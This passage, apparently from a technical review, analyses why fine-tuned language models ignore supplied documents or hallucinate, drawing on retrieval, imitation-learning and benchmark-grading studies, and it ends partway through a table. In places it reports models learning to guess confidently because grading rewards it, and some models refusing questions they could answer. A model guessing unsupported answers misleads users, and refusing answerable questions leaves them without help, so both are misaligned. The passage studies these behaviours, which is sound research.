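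As Llama 2 trained on the TULU collection, the share of questions about invented world events that it answered from the text it was given rose from 40% to almost 90% early on and then declined. Meanwhile, its average score on standard benchmarks, including the reading-comprehension test SQuAD, kept improving. The peak often came well before the model had seen all the training examples once. Telling the model to answer only from the text did not prevent the decline.

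To find out why the model's reliance on the supplied text fell, Goyal and colleagues changed the training data, mostly using Llama 2 and a dataset called Alpaca. They first removed the 5% of examples that mentioned countries or capitals and tested the model on capitals. Reliance still fell, so the model was not simply memorising the tested facts. It also fell when they kept only the 30% or so of examples that came with a text, and even when they trained on SQuAD, where every passage contains the answer word for word.

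It did help to remove the quarter of examples whose answers the model could most easily predict without the text. Reliance on the text then barely dropped on Alpaca and did not drop on SQuAD. The paper gives the example of a passage about someone who loved playing the violin. The model can answer from memory what Einstein played, but it needs the passage to answer the same question about an unknown person named Emmy.

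Goyal and colleagues explain the rise and fall using a one-layer version of the transformer, the usual design of language models. Its input has three tokens: a context, a subject and a relation, such as "Bangkok", "Thailand" and "capital". The model has to output the context token, and its attention weights determine how much the context and the subject each contribute. For an unfamiliar subject, only the context helps. For a familiar one like Thailand, the subject already indicates the answer more strongly than the context does.

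At the start of fine-tuning, the unfamiliar examples have a high loss. They dominate the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the weights, so attention moves towards the context. Once the model has learned to use the context, the loss on these examples is low and the familiar examples dominate the gradient. For familiar examples, the subject predicts the answer better than the context does, so attention moves back towards the subject. The model is then more likely to follow its memory when the context contradicts it.

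The proof covers only two training steps. It assumes a suitable learning rate, at least as many unfamiliar examples as familiar ones, and no change to the weights that store most of the facts. If training also changes those weights, the model starts to memorise the unfamiliar answers, and they become familiar. Adding examples that ask for a known fact without any context strengthens the shift of attention towards the subject. In Llama 2, as in the theory, average attention to the context rose and then fell during training on Alpaca, but Goyal and colleagues do not claim that this caused the change in its answers.

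This is consistent with the result about the lowest loss. When a text and the model's memory agree, the model can reach a low loss by using either, so the data determine which one it should follow only if they include examples in which the two disagree. Goyal and colleagues added such examples, with swapped names, equal to 10% of Alpaca's size. The model then relied more on the altered biographies but did no better on the altered sayings, and its SQuAD accuracy fell from 76% to 62%.

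The examples that caused the decline in these experiments were not mismatched, since their texts contained the answers. Mismatched examples could plausibly have a similar effect when the model already knows the answer, because their documents contribute nothing, much as if the question had been asked without any context. Goyal and colleagues did not test this. Their filter would also be a poor way to remove mismatched examples in general, because it discards answers that are easy to predict without the document. A reference answer full of unfamiliar facts that the document lacks is hard to predict with or without it, so the filter would keep it.

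Long answers probably make the problem worse. During training, the model predicts each word of the reference answer after seeing the words before it, and those earlier words often reveal the rest. In an example from Goyal and colleagues, the model must list the top scorers from a country named in the context. Once it has seen the first player's name, it can infer the country and continue from memory. A 131-word answer gives the model many more chances to do this than a short one.

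Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, also found that fine-tuned models became worse at using text supplied by the user. An earlier version, *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024), attributes this to training data in which few instructions depend on such text, so models learn to give the user's words less weight. Goyal and colleagues' explanation is similar, because in both a model keeps using a text only if enough training answers require it. The earlier version also reports better results when a special token marks the examples that depend on the user's text.

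### Imitating someone who knows more

In the example with 100 questions, the model guesses because the people it imitates knew something that it doesn't. Leo Gao made the general argument in a blog post, *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, by December 2021. Behaviour cloning means training a model to reproduce what human demonstrators did. Let x be the demonstrator's action and h the information that the demonstrator had but the model lacks. The probability that the model learns is

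P(x) = Σₕ P(x | h) P(h)

Drawing an action from P(x) is equivalent to drawing a value of h at random, according to how plausible it is, and then acting as if that value were known. For the jellyfish answer, h would include the percentage of water. The Reddit user stated this figure without hedging, so a model that imitates such answers without knowing the figure will pick a plausible one and state it without hedging too.

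Gao notes that, in theory, the developer could fix this by putting everything the demonstrator knew into the model's input, as a fully matched supporting document would. But people use a great deal of information that they never write down, and if the developer leaves something out, nothing in the model's behavior will show that it is missing. Gao also points out the reverse problem, in which a model with more information than its demonstrator had learns to gather information it doesn't need.

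John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the argument to fine-tuning in a 2023 talk reported by The Decoder. He pictures a model's knowledge as a graph of facts and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads from it. If developers train the model to give "sci-fi" as the genre of Star Wars and the graph contains that fact, the model learns to answer from the graph. If they train it to give "Solo" as the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and the graph lacks that fact, the model learns to give answers that the graph doesn't support, even though the training answer is correct. Schulman expects the same effect when developers train a small model on a larger one's answers, since the small model learns to copy them without having the knowledge behind them.

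Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, applies the argument only to questions that a model has to answer from memory, where "supervised training teaches the model to lie". Goldberg considers training by imitation very effective for tasks based on a supplied text. A mismatched example falls between the two because it looks like a task based on a text, but the model can produce part of the reference answer only from memory or by guessing.

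The argument is weakest on how the model generalises from being trained on an answer it didn't know. Goldberg accepts that it might memorise that answer, which would do no harm. The harm comes only if it learns a general habit of making things up. If the model already knew every fact in the training data, the habits "answer if you know" and "always answer" would fit the data equally well. Each unfamiliar fact favours "always answer", because a model that answers only when it knows would not have answered there. Training only on familiar facts stops the data from favouring "always answer", but it doesn't teach the model to decline, since no training answer shows it how.

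Readers of Goldberg's post objected that fine-tuning usually changes weights throughout the model, so it might add the missing fact to the graph. They also argued that in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, models trained by imitation hallucinated less than both the untuned models and models trained further with human feedback. Another reader replied that the comparison with human feedback held only for the largest model, and by a small margin. Unlike later experiments, these comparisons don't separate familiar from unfamiliar training facts.

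### Errors without mismatched examples

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pre-training and the usual way of grading models are enough to produce hallucinations, by which they mean plausible falsehoods. Their mathematical result assumes that the training data contain no errors.

They begin with a simpler task, telling valid statements from errors. The test set is half valid statements drawn from the training distribution and half errors picked at random. Any language model can do this task if a statement counts as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Let err be the share of false statements that the model generates and err_iiv the share of statements that it misclassifies in this test. With |V| for the number of valid statements, Kalai and colleagues prove that

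err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their total probability in the data.

For example, a person's birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model that has never seen the date gives each day a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so it classifies every date as an error. It misclassifies the right date, which makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 0.5. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, and the model does state a wrong date 364 times out of 365.

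A model that always said "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be badly calibrated, because the text it learned from gives dates. Pre-training works against that kind of miscalibration, because if δ, which measures it, were not zero, the model could lower its loss by scaling the probabilities of the statements above the threshold up or down.

For facts that follow no pattern, the bound depends on how many appear exactly once in the training data, since that number can be used to estimate how many never appeared. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a pre-trained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models make few errors on facts that recur often, such as the capitals of countries.

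*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) adds that removing errors from the training text and including "I don't know" answers would not prevent most hallucinations. Relabelling eliminated every guess in the example of the 100 questions because the model could see that the document lacked the answer. Nothing in a question about a stranger's birthday shows whether the date was in the training data. A model can therefore learn more easily to decline when a document is insufficient than when its own memory is.

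The argument about grading concerns later stages of development. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On the 100 questions, a model that guesses would score 82.5 on average, and one that answers "I don't know" when the document doesn't help would score 65. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. Supplying documents doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still raises the expected score whenever a search fails. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a penalty for errors in the question itself. With a penalty of three points, each guess between two equally likely answers would lose a point on average, and answering would raise the expected score only above 75% confidence.

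The 2026 paper gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong, yet it scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which declined more often and made far fewer errors. In another test, four leading models answered each question twice and abstained if their two answers disagreed. All four made fewer errors but gave fewer right answers, so their accuracy fell. These results show that models can score higher on accuracy by guessing than by abstaining. Developers who choose models by such scores plausibly end up with models that guess more, but the results don't measure how much of the guessing comes from this.

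Pre-training may also explain why models sometimes overlook evidence in the prompt. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked models to choose between two similar scientists from a description that ended with a fact ruling one of them out. Across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting, the error rate on 2,925 questions ranged from 2.5% to 37%. In many of these errors, the model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately. Hu and colleagues propose that associations common in pre-training override the decisive detail. Their theorem adds little support, since it assumes that the prompt doesn't change the relative plausibility of the two candidates. The errors show that a model can have the necessary information and still not use it, but these models had also been fine-tuned, so pre-training may not be the only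 cause.

### What the accounts predict differently

Three of the accounts give different predictions for the same training example, depending on whether its document contains the answer and whether the model can already answer correctly without the document. The entries for the lowest loss assume that the model can distinguish good documents from useless ones.

| Training example | Lowest loss | Goyal's gradient argument | Imitation argument |
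|---|---|---|---|
| Document has the answer, model does not know it | Model learns to read the document | More reliance on documents | No harm |
| Document has the answer, model knows it | Reading and recall both fit | Less reliance on documents late in training | No harm |
| Document lacks the answer, model knows it | Model learns to answer from memory | Probably less reliance on documents | No harm |
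| Document lacks the answer, model does not know it | Model learns to guess | No clear prediction | Model learns to state things it does not know |

If the gradient argument is right, a developer could remove every mismatched example and still see the model rely less on its documents as training continues. Reliance would peak early and then fall. The lowest-loss account gives no reason to expect that fall, since a model closer to the optimum should use good documents at least as well as before.

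If the imitation argument is correct, the same dataset will do more harm to a small model than to a large one that has already learned most of the facts in it.

On Kalai and colleagues' account, much of the problem comes from outside the fine-tuning data. A model should already state false birthdays before fine-tuning, and it should still get rare facts wrong after a developer removes every example whose answer is not supported by its source documents. If their argument about grading is right, developers who penalize wrong answers when selecting models should get models that guess less, even if the question-answering data stay the same.

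## Tests that swap the documents given to ELI5 models

The first hint that models trained on ELI5 might not use their documents came from comparing models trained with and without documents.

### Training with and without documents

Fan and colleagues trained two versions of an encoder-decoder model, in which one part of the network processes the input and another writes the output. The version that received only the question scored 22.7 on ROUGE-L, and the version that also received the supporting document scored 22.8. A plain language model scored lower with documents (20.5) than without them (23.1).

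The documents did help on a narrower test. Fan and colleagues gave each model the beginning of a reference answer and checked whether it could predict the next noun. The encoder-decoder model was right 21.7% of the time without the document and 27.6% with it, and it also improved on verbs and adjectives. The plain language model did not improve. So a model can use information from a document even when its complete answers are no closer to the reference than they are without it.

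This comparison can't show whether a particular model relies on its documents, because the two versions may have reached the same score in different ways. The version with documents might depend on them heavily, while the other learned to answer without them. To test whether a model relies on its documents, researchers have to keep the model fixed and change only the documents it is given.

### How Krishna and colleagues built their system

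Krishna and colleagues ran that test on a system with two parts, a retriever that searches Wikipedia and a generator that writes the answer. ELI5 has no training labels that show which Wikipedia passages answer a question, so they trained the retriever on the questions and their Reddit answers. The retriever turns each text into a list of 128 numbers, a vector. With **q**ᵢ for the vector of question i and **a**ᵢ for the vector of its answer, training reduces

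loss = −Σᵢ log [ exp(**q**ᵢ · **a**ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(**q**ᵢ · **a**ⱼ) ]

The lower sum runs over all the answers in a batch of 12,288 examples. The loss falls when a question's vector moves closer to its own answer's vector and away from the others. After training, the retriever compares the question with Wikipedia paragraphs instead of answers and returns the seven closest. This works to some extent because the answers and the Wikipedia passages are both about a paragraph long, but the retriever has learned to look for text that resembles a Reddit reply.

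The generator was a Routing Transformer with 486 million parameters, a model that can process long inputs because each token attends to only some of the others. Krishna and colleagues trained it on about 28,000 books published before 1919, then fine-tuned it on ELI5 with the retrieved passages in its input. The system led the KILT leaderboard for ELI5, with a ROUGE-L score of 23.2 on the test questions. Two earlier systems with retrieval, BART + DPR and RAG, scored 17.4 and 14.1.

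### Random passages at answering time

Krishna and colleagues then replaced the retrieved passages with random paragraphs from Wikipedia. They did this only when the model answered validation questions and left its weights unchanged. Roy (2021), one of the three researchers, instead attributes the random-passage score to "fine-tuning an RT model with random retrievals" in a Google blog post, *Progress and Challenges in Long-Form Open-Domain Question Answering*. That would be a different experiment, since it would change the training data. The paper states that the swap took place "at inference time", and its more detailed account is probably correct.

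The test used two values of p, a setting that controls how freely the model chooses its words. At each step, the model draws the next token from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. A value of 0.6 keeps the model close to its most probable wording, and 0.9 allows more variety.

| Measure | Setting | Retrieved passages | Random passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L against the reference answers | p = 0.6 | 24.42 | 24.20 |
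| | p = 0.9 | 22.62 | 22.56 |
| Nouns, names and numbers shared with the retrieved passages | p = 0.6 | 34.4% | 31.7% |
| | p = 0.9 | 32.4% | 30.2% |
| Raters who thought it answered the question better | p = 0.6 | 40% | 33% |
| | p = 0.9 | 31% | 37% |

The ROUGE-L scores are nearly identical, but the metric is so insensitive to answer quality on ELI5 that it could easily miss the effect of better documents. An answer that only repeats the question five times scores 20.0 on the validation set. The system's answers scored 24.4 and the longest human answer to each question scored 21.2, although raters preferred the human answer by 68% to 14%.

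The word overlap is more informative. It leaves out words that already appear in the question, and it compares both sets of answers with the retrieved passages, which the model did not receive in the random condition. If the model had taken much of its content from those passages, removing them should have cut the overlap sharply, but it fell by less than three points. Most of the shared words must therefore come from the topic, since any two texts about jellyfish are likely to mention nerves and water.

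The human ratings rule out a large benefit from the retrieved passages but not a moderate one. At p = 0.6, raters chose the answer written with retrieved passages 78 times and the answer written with random passages 64 times, with 51 ties. If the ratings are independent, the true preference could be from about 5 points in favour of random passages to 19 points in favour of retrieved ones. The raters were volunteers, mostly computer science graduate students.

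Some of the evaluators also judged which answer was more factually correct. At p = 0.6, they chose the answer generated with retrieved passages ten times and the one generated with random passages twice, with nine ties. At p = 0.9, they chose the answer with retrieved passages 23 times and the one with random passages 29 times. Krishna and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from the smaller sample at p = 0.6, and the two results together show no clear effect of retrieval on accuracy.

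They also report that retrieval lowered the model's perplexity from 18.1 to 17.8. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so the typical probability of the correct next token rose from about 5.5% to 5.6%. The passages seem to have helped this model slightly, but too little to make a visible difference to its answers.

Other systems may have the same problem. BART, which answered without any documents, scored 20.6 on the leaderboard, higher than the two systems that combined it with retrieval. Those systems differ in other ways too, and nobody swapped their documents, so the scores only suggest that they gained little from retrieval.

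### Poor matches or repeated questions

Krishna and colleagues suspect that their model learned to ignore retrieval because the reference answers matched the passages poorly. The other possible reason they give is that many validation questions are paraphrases of training questions.

Fan and colleagues had tried to prevent such repeats by choosing validation and test questions with no close neighbour by TF-IDF similarity. But that measure depends on shared words, so it misses questions that ask the same thing in different words.

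To measure the overlap, Krishna and colleagues took 300 validation questions and had their retriever find the seven most similar training questions for each. Three crowd workers rated each pair, and the researchers checked the ratings. They found at least one paraphrase for 81% of the validation questions and a training question on a similar topic for all of them. Agreement between the workers was only fair, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A paraphrase classifier found a match for just 44% of the validation questions, though the researchers saw it miss many paraphrases that were worded differently.

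A system can do well on such questions by reusing answers from the training set. Krishna and colleagues looked up the seven nearest training questions and returned the longest answer to any of them. This scored 21.1 ROUGE-L on the validation set, above both RAG and BART + DPR. Choosing the answer that best matched the reference scored 28.5, above their own system.

Their model also had ample opportunity to memorise answers. It trained for 100,000 steps of 128 examples each, enough to go through the 272,634 training questions about 47 times. One answer it wrote with random passages explains how to protect electronics from solar flares with a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks electric fields. The model can't have learned that from books from before 1919. Since the fine-tuning loss covered only the answers, it most likely learned it from Reddit replies in the training set.

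If memorised answers were the whole explanation, however, the model should do worse on questions it had not seen in any form. It scored 24.6 on questions that the classifier labelled as having a paraphrase in the training set and 24.2 on the rest. With the crowd workers' labels, it scored slightly higher on the new questions, 24.8 against 24.3. These comparisons use ROUGE-L, and the crowd workers' labels leave only 53 new questions, so they are weak evidence against the explanation. A better test would swap the documents only when the model answers the new questions. If the answers still did not change, repeated questions could not be the main reason. Krishna and colleagues do not report this test.

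For roughly 23% of questions, the retriever had found a page that annotators had marked as containing the answer. On these questions, ROUGE-L was 23.74 with the retrieved passages and 23.91 with random ones. The model hardly used the retrieved passages even when it had a relevant page, so poor retrieval alone is unlikely to explain why the swap had no effect.

The result does not favour either explanation, though. A model that learned to ignore passages because they were usually poor would also ignore a good one, and a model that has memorised the answer can answer without it. This group also probably contains a larger share of questions with a training paraphrase than the whole set does, since by the classifier's labels the retriever's first result was an annotated page for 17.0% of those questions and 10.4% of the others.

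Both causes may have contributed, and they could reinforce each other. As the model memorises the training answers, the passages help it less in predicting them. Goyal and colleagues found a similar pattern in their experiments, where reliance on supplied text fell as training continued. A third possible cause is that the model, a fairly small network trained mainly on old books, was poor at extracting facts from an encyclopedia.

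### From ignored documents to hallucination

Krishna and colleagues never varied how well the documents matched the answers in the training data, so they could not show that poor matches caused the model to ignore its passages. They also did not count unsupported claims or test whether the model could decline to answer. The often-quoted figure of 65% does not apply to their passages because those came from Wikipedia.

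Hwang and colleagues' unqualified claim about hallucination therefore goes well beyond the study they cite. The study supports only the narrower conclusion that one model fine-tuned on ELI5 made almost no visible use of its passages, possibly because the passages matched the answers poorly.

### Larger models that were not fine-tuned on ELI5

Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on larger models and got the opposite result. They asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, and Alpaca, an open model with seven billion parameters, to answer the 271 ELI5 questions for which they had collected documents. Each model answered without documents, with several sets of relevant documents, and with documents for another question. The researchers told the models to use information from any documents they were given.

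To see what the models took from the documents, Chen and colleagues used an entailment model to estimate how many answer sentences followed from the pages WebGPT had found for each question.

| Documents in the input | GPT-3.5 | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 32% |
| WebGPT's pages for this question | 74% | 60% |
| WebGPT's pages for another question | 34% | 28% |

When GPT-3.5 had another question's documents, its answers were only as well supported as those it wrote without documents. They were also the most similar to the answers it wrote without documents. Human annotators checked answers to 100 of the questions and found an even larger effect. They judged that WebGPT's pages fully supported 85% of GPT-3.5's sentences when it had those pages and 22% when it had no documents.

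The order of information within the answers also suggests that the models were using the documents. Material from early in the documents tended to appear early in the answer, and this pattern weakened when Chen and colleagues shuffled the documents.

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier study to the two causes Krishna and colleagues proposed, poor passages during fine-tuning and repeated questions. The models in the new test were not fine-tuned specifically on ELI5, but they were also much larger, had been trained differently and were explicitly told to use the documents. Any of these differences could explain the result. Chen and colleagues also suspect that ELI5 was among the tasks used to generate Alpaca's training data, so Alpaca may have been indirectly trained on it.

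WebGPT was fine-tuned with evidence in its input. The annotators found that its documents fully supported 95% of its sentences, compared with 85% for GPT-3.5 and 61% for Alpaca when they had the same documents. This suggests that fine-tuning on long answers can make a model more faithful to its documents when the training examples are suitable. However, the three models are very different, and Chen and colleagues could not swap WebGPT's documents because they had only its published answers.

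They also read a sample of the sentences that annotators had marked as unsupported, which came to 92 after excluding annotation errors. The documents contained an answer to the question in 42 of these cases and lacked one in the other 50. Most of the sentences, 77, added facts that the documents never mention, such as where to buy shares in an answer about the stock market. The other 15 combined information from the documents incorrectly. The models therefore often went beyond their documents even when those contained an answer.

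When given unrelated documents, GPT-4 often declined to answer, and its average reply fell from 480 words without documents to 37, whereas GPT-3.5 still wrote 183 words. A model can therefore pass the swap test, in the sense that it stops using irrelevant text, and still answer a question that its documents do not cover.

### Unsupported content in models without this training

If mismatched examples were the main source of unsupported content, models not trained on them should produce much less of it. Alessandro Stolfo's *Groundedness in Retrieval-augmented Long-form Generation* gives some idea of how much models produce without fine-tuning on a long-form question-answering dataset. Stolfo gave models from four families a few worked examples in the prompt, then used an entailment model to compare each sentence they wrote with the retrieved documents and with similar passages from pre-training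 text.

When Pythia 12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, answered ambiguous factual questions from the dataset ASQA, only about 44% of its sentences had support in either source. Even in answers that contained at least one correct item, nearly half of the sentences had no support. When asked which waters surround Cabo San Lucas in Mexico, the model correctly named the Pacific Ocean and the Gulf of California but wrongly added that the gulf connects the Pacific to the Atlantic.

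For two of the three datasets, Stolfo supplied the documents from which the answer follows. Many sentences in the correct answers still had no support, so poor retrieval was not the only cause. Larger models and models fine-tuned to follow instructions gave better-supported answers. Beam search, which keeps several candidate answers in play while choosing words, also helped, partly because it led the model to copy more from the documents.

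These figures probably overstate the problem. The check compared each sentence with one document at a time, so a sentence that correctly combined two documents could count as unsupported. Stolfo also retrieved only five pre-training passages per sentence, and for some models used a substitute for the actual pre-training text. Stolfo never swapped the documents, so the study doesn't show how much any model relied on them. It does show that a model can produce plenty of unsupported content without fine-tuning on data like ELI5, so finding such content in an ELI5 model doesn't prove that the dataset caused it.

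### Document tests in 2025 and 2026

Newer studies mostly confirm that the documents given to current models affect their answers. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025), models including GPT-5 answered health questions more accurately with one helpful document than with none, and did worst with deliberately misleading ones. In *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025), every setup except Mistral 8B gave more of the correct answers on ASQA when models had retrieved information.

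*VELD-QA* (2026) measures the effect of a search missing the right page of a long document by comparing models that receive the right pages directly with the same models when they depend on a search. Claude models and GPT-6 Astra lost 1.9 to 4.2 points when the search found all the right pages, but 35 to 39 points when it missed one. Two older Gemini models lost 20 to 26 points even when the search succeeded. In 87% of those errors, they cited the right page but took the wrong value from it. A swap test would not reveal this fault, because a model that misreads the right page is still using its documents and would react to a swap.

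The choice of replacement also matters. *Found but Not Read* (2026) replaces the right pages with pages that the search ranked low, keeping the total at 16 so that a change in length can't explain the result. About three quarters of the benefit that models got from extracted text depended on having the right pages. Random text can also affect results. In *The Power of Noise* (2024), adding random documents to the retrieved ones usually raised accuracy, in one case by 35%, and a repeat of the experiment in *The Powerless Noise* (2026) showed the same general pattern. Random passages could therefore have helped Krishna and colleagues' model for reasons unrelated to the passages' content, though nothing in the model's results points to this.

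The effects of training can also be mistaken for the use of documents. *Evaluating Compressed Memory* (2026) compares a model that receives compressed documents with one that has had no further training and one trained on a constant input that carries no information. In 7% of cases, the model with the document beat the untrained model but lost to the one trained on the constant input. An improvement over a model without documents therefore does not prove that the documents caused it, and a fair control needs the same amount of training.

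Long answers remain hard to judge, even with better tools than ROUGE-L. Ghosh, Mukhopadhyay and Chatterjee (2026), in *Assessing the Downstream Utility of Evidence-Aware Retrieval in RAG*, filtered the passages given to a model, and human annotators confirmed that the filter tended to keep the ones with useful evidence. They then had two language models grade the same answers, and whether better evidence appeared to help depended on the grader. Qwen's grades showed that the filter had improved the answers, while Claude's showed essentially no improvement.

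A model's score can also change little even when the model uses the documents. *GPBam* (2026) tests models on essay questions from German public law exams. Better search roughly tripled the share of relevant legal provisions that the models received, but the largest gain in essay score was 4.13 points. Two of the models did not improve significantly with any search method, yet gained about three points when they received the right provisions directly. The names of the provisions alone did not help, so the gain came from the wording of the law. Much of an essay's score depends on things that documents can't supply, and the same may be true of an explanation on Reddit.

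None of these newer studies repeats the swap on a model fine-tuned on ELI5, so the 2021 result still rests on one small system. A model can also learn to rely too much on its documents. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that this happened when the synthetic examples for long-input training consisted only of questions to be answered from supplied documents. To measure the problem, its developers took factual questions and checked whether the model became less accurate when documents that did not contain the answers were added.

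## Experiments that vary whether the training documents hold the answer

The document swaps did not show whether poorly matched training data make a model ignore its documents. Of the experiments that change the training data, the one by Joren and colleagues comes closest to testing the claim about hallucination, and its clearest result is about declining to answer.

### Fine-tuning on answers that the documents do not give

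Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B Instruct, an open model that already declined some questions. They trained one copy on 2,000 questions from MuSiQue and another on 2,000 from HotPotQA. Each question came with some text, and they trained both copies to give the short reference answer every time.

Much of this text was insufficient. The HotPotQA questions came from the development set, where the rater judged only 44% of the texts sufficient, compared with more than 88% in the ordinary training set. So in roughly 1,100 of the 2,000 examples, the model had to produce an answer that its text did not establish. The share for MuSiQue was probably similar, since the rater found insufficient text for just over half of its development questions.

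They then gave each model 500 test questions and had a language model compare the replies with the reference answers. They call any wrong reply a hallucination, whether or not the text supports it. The table gives percentages.

| Mistral 7B | MuSiQue: correct | declined | wrong | HotPotQA: correct | declined | wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned, no text | 6.6 | 29.8 | 63.6 | 32.0 | 7.6 | 60.4 |
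| Not fine-tuned, with text | 28.8 | 11.8 | 59.4 | 46.6 | 9.2 | 44.2 |
| Fine-tuned, every target an answer | 31.4 | 0 | 68.6 | 43.4 | 0 | 56.6 |
| Fine-tuned, 20% of targets "I don't know", chosen at random | 23.0 | 1.2 | 75.8 | 41.6 | 0.8 | 57.6 |
| Fine-tuned, 20% "I don't know", all on insufficient text | 23.0 | 2.2 | 74.8 | 41.2 | 2.0 | 56.8 |

After fine-tuning on answers alone, the model never declined a question. On MuSiQue, it had previously declined 59 of the 500 questions, and after fine-tuning it got 13 more right and 46 more wrong. On HotPotQA, it had previously declined 46, and after fine-tuning it got 16 fewer right and 62 more wrong. The changes in correct answers are small enough to be chance, but the increases in wrong answers are larger than sampling error alone would usually produce.

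The fine-tuned model still used the text, however. It answered 31.4% of the MuSiQue questions correctly with text, while the original model answered only 6.6% correctly without any. Fine-tuning on 2,000 examples could hardly have taught it enough answers to new questions to explain the difference.

### Why a few refusals barely helped

Joren and colleagues changed 400 of the 2,000 training answers to "I don't know", expecting the model to decline to answer more often. It declined to answer at most 2.2% of the test questions, still far fewer than before fine-tuning.

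Training that came close to the lowest possible loss should have had a larger effect. A model whose probabilities matched the training data would give "I don't know" a probability of about 20% on average. When all the changes were made to examples with insufficient text, that reply made up about 36% of the HotPotQA targets for such examples. If the model could recognise insufficient text, "I don't know" would then often be its most probable reply, because the remaining probability would be spread over many possible names and dates.

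But the training was brief, with only two passes through the data of 125 updates each. The researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. For each dataset, they kept the model from after the first or second pass, whichever gave more correct answers. Declining to answer earned no credit in this comparison, so it can favour a model that guesses.

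They warn that the training was "not smooth" and that different checkpoints gave very different results. This may explain why, on MuSiQue, the models trained with some refusals got only 23% of the questions right, compared with 31.4% for the model trained without any, even though they refused barely more often. If two training runs can differ by eight points for no clear reason, the nine-point increase in wrong answers on MuSiQue could also be partly due to chance. The disappearance of refusals is more credible, because it happened on both datasets and is what one would expect from the loss.

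### The comparison that is missing

The experiment included no model trained only on documents sufficient to answer the questions. Such a model's training data would also have contained 2,000 answers and no refusals, so it too might have stopped declining to answer. The results therefore can't separate the effect of insufficient documents from the effect of training without refusals.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) come closer to that comparison in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*. They wrote pairs of nearly identical texts for the same question, one containing the answer and the other with the key information removed or blurred. They then trained models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several replies to each question and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. When the text lacked the information needed to answer, declining earned one point and answering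 lost one. When the text contained it, a correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer earned nothing and declining lost one.

Experiments on three models varied, from 0 to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points, the share of training texts that were sufficient to answer the question. As the share grew, the models answered better when the text was sufficient and declined fewer questions that they could have answered from it. But they also answered more often when the text was insufficient, and gave more unsupported answers.

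At the top of this range, every training document contained its answer. The trend therefore suggests that supplying such documents isn't enough to keep a model from answering too readily, and that it also needs examples in which declining is right. Joren and colleagues' model might have stopped declining even if every document had contained its answer. The comparison is inexact because this reward explicitly penalised refusals when the text was sufficient, whereas training by imitation only makes refusals less probable.

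Zhang, Peng and colleagues also found that models can learn to decline for the wrong reason. In one experiment, the training texts that contained the answer all came with questions that require combining several facts, and those that lacked it all came with questions that require only one. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, then declined 62% of the one-fact questions whose text contained the answer and answered 63% of the multi-fact questions whose text did not. When the question types were swapped, it declined 96% of the multi-fact questions whose text contained the answer and answered 83% of the one-fact questions whose text did not. The model had learned to recognise the kind of question instead of checking the text. When both kinds of text came with the same questions, each of these error rates was between 8% and 18%.

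A developer who adds refusals to a dataset like ELI5 could have the same problem. If questions about some topics usually come with poor documents, a model could lower its loss by refusing questions about those topics. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that models became overconfident when given unhelpful passages, but sometimes refused questions they could have answered correctly.

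### Removing the answer on purpose

Some developers deliberately create training examples whose documents don't contain the answer. In *RAFT*, Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024) wanted a model to answer questions about a fixed collection of documents, such as a company's files or a software library's manual. They compare this to studying for an open-book exam when you already know which book will be used.

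Each training example has a question, several documents and an answer with an explanation that quotes the relevant document. In a chosen share of the examples, one document contains the answer and the others are distractors. In the rest, Zhang, Patil and colleagues remove the document with the answer but leave the target answer and explanation unchanged.

In one example from Zhang, Patil and colleagues, the question asks where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. The target answer quotes a passage that places it in Delhi. If that passage were missing, the model would still have to answer "Delhi" and supply the quotation. Zhang, Patil and colleagues say that examples with the passage missing force the model to memorise answers. A model that has not memorised the passage can only invent a quotation, which is a particularly clear case of the harm that concerns critics of mismatched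 data.

Yet leaving the document with the answer out of some training examples sometimes improved accuracy. Zhang, Patil and colleagues trained versions of Llama 2 7B with different shares of examples that included that document, and tested them on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotPotQA. The best share was 40% for one dataset, 60% for another and 100% for the third.

The test always included that document, along with four distractors, and measured only whether the final answer was right. It therefore couldn't distinguish answers taken from the document from answers the model remembered. When the source is missing in training, the model can reduce its loss by storing the fact in its weights. The test questions concern the same collection of documents, so a stored fact can still help when the model misreads the source. Even checking whether the document supports the answer would often miss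 the difference, because a remembered answer will usually agree with the document provided. The test also never penalized the model for failing to decline, because every question came with its source.

Results from the same study show that accuracy can be a poor measure of how much a model uses its documents. The table compares *RAFT* with ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers alone. In the last three tests, the model must write working calls to machine-learning software.

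| Test | Trained without documents, tested without | Trained without documents, tested with | *RAFT*, tested with documents |
|---|---|---|---|
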